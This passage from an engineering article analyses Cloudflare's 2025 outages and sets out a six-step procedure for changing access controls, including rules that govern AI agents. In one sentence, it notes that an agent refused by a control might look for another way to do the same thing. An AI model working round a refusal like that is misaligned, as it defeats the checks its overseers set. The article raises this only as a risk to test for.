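Cloudflare's statement that the file doubled in size doesn't fully explain the crash, because doubling the 60 features in use gives only 120. Cloudflare also says the change "more than" doubled the rows and the bad file had over 200 features. The file must have more than tripled or contained more than the features in use.

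Cloudflare was updating the database gradually. Every five minutes, the program produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error, so engineers suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time.

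| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32–13:05 | Engineers investigate a storage service, Workers KV, that seems to be the source |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and the login product Access bypass the faulty software, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the cause |
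| 14:24 | They stop new files and test an old one |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

By this timeline, most traffic recovered about three hours after the first errors, and engineers spent more than two of those hours finding the cause, so a better diagnosis would have saved more time than faster tools for replacing the file. If each server had reported its file version along with its errors, engineers might have noticed much sooner that the errors came and went with the bad files.

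The same file affected two versions of Cloudflare's software differently. The newer version returned errors, while the older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Websites that blocked bots therefore blocked people too, while websites that ignored the score were unaffected. So a check that fails without an error can still fail closed, depending on how others use its result.

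Other controls failed too. Most people who tried to log in through Access couldn't, although existing sessions continued. Many customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down. Cloudflare's internal security systems also kept some engineers from the tools they needed (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare has since created backup authorisation routes for 18 important services.

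### A procedure for changing a control

These outages suggest six steps for changing a permission rule, a reviewer's instructions or the settings of a log.

**1. Validating internal configuration.** Both companies trusted data because their own systems had produced it. The software that loads a rule file should check it as strictly as one from an outside source, and reject any file that has blank fields or duplicates or exceeds the size limit. When it rejects a file, it should keep using the old one and raise an alarm. A file that differs greatly from the last one, such as one that has suddenly grown by half, may still be valid, but a further check can hold it until someone reviews it.

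**2. New rules should first run in observe-only mode.** The system applies the new rules to real requests and records their decisions, but enforces only the old rules. Cloudflare tests new firewall rules this way before releasing them, and Azure's content filter has an "Annotate only" setting that labels text without blocking it. This mode can't show how an agent will react to a refusal, including whether it will look for another way to do the same thing. That needs a separate test with disposable data.

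**3. Compare the decisions.** Suppose both sets of rules judge 10,000 requests:

| | New rules allow | New rules refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules allow | 9,900 | 35 |
| Old rules refuse | 5 | 60 |

Someone should read all 40 disagreements. The 35 new refusals may interrupt legitimate work, but the five new permissions matter more, since nobody is likely to complain about them. A comparison with no disagreements may only mean that the new rule never ran. Google's release went smoothly for that reason. The team should add test requests, including malformed ones, that trigger every new rule.

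**4. Release in stages.** The change should reach a small share of agents or servers first, and the software should reverse it automatically if errors rise. If a fault stops every request it affects and takes 20 minutes to detect and reverse, releasing to everyone causes a 20-minute outage for all agents or servers. Releasing to 1% first limits that outage to the 1%.

Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose the first stage handles 100 requests an hour, and the fault affects one request in 200. The fault has a 39% chance of appearing within the first hour, and the stage would have to run for about six hours to raise that chance to 95%. The stages must also cover everything the change produces. Cloudflare updated its database gradually, but each bad file it produced went to the entire network.

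Cloudflare has since built a tool called Snapstone, which releases configuration gradually, monitors the results and reverses bad changes. Cloudflare says the system would now detect a repeat of the November change before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. This prediction is plausible because the fault caused obvious errors as soon as a server read the file. However, an alarm based on errors would miss a rule that allows too much without causing any.

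**5. Each change should have a rollback and a switch-off, both tested.** A rollback restores the previous version, while a switch-off disables the new part. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets government technology policy, asks for both in its guidance on AI agents. Rolling back permissions can restore access for an employee who has since left, so the software has to reapply recent removals afterwards.

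Switching something off can also cause an outage, as happened at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. The company was rushing to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and began gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off with a switch that reached every server within seconds.

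Cloudflare had used the switch many times, but never on that type of rule. The software skipped the rule as intended, then crashed while looking for the rule's results because of a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of its web traffic. After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to release configuration changes in stages, but it hadn't finished rolling out that system. Teams should test the switch on every type of rule it can disable, and apply each switch-off in stages unless the emergency is already affecting everyone.

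**6. Monitoring should run outside the system it monitors.** Google needed about an hour to publish its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too. Ventrata began investigating about 42 minutes after the outage started, and named Google as the cause 18 minutes later.

A simple monitor is a script on another company's servers that regularly sends two harmless requests, one that the control should allow and one that it should refuse:

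| Request it should allow | Request it should refuse | Likely state of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Refused | Working |
| Refused | Refused | Failing closed, or too strict |
| Allowed | Allowed | Failing open |
| Refused | Allowed | Wrong rules loaded |

The second request is the important one, because users are unlikely to report a control that has stopped blocking anything. A second monitor elsewhere also helps, since an outside service can happen to fail at the same time, as Cloudflare's status page did.

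### The cost of going slowly

Staged releases delay protection against urgent threats. Cloudflare updated its bot detector every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods, and the React flaw was dangerous enough to justify hurrying. Cloudflare still concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

A rough calculation can help decide whether to release a change instantly or in stages. Suppose a staged release takes four hours longer. An instant release has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and a staged one has a 0.1% chance. The staged release then saves $9,000 on average (0.9% × $1 million). An instant release is worth the risk only if the threat it is meant to stop would do more than $9,000 of damage in those four hours, or $2,250 an hour. An active theft of customer data probably would, while a flaw that nobody has yet exploited might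 not. Few companies know these probabilities, but they can estimate them from the share of their past changes that caused outages.

The company can reduce the conflict by keeping a fast route for narrow changes in a format it has already tested, such as blocking one token, one agent or one internet address. Those changes should still pass validation, and the software should refuse any that would affect more than a set share of requests. A new type of rule, or a change to the size of a file, should go through the stages even when it is urgent, though each stage might last minutes instead of hours. An urgent rule should expire after a day or two unless it has passed the normal tests.
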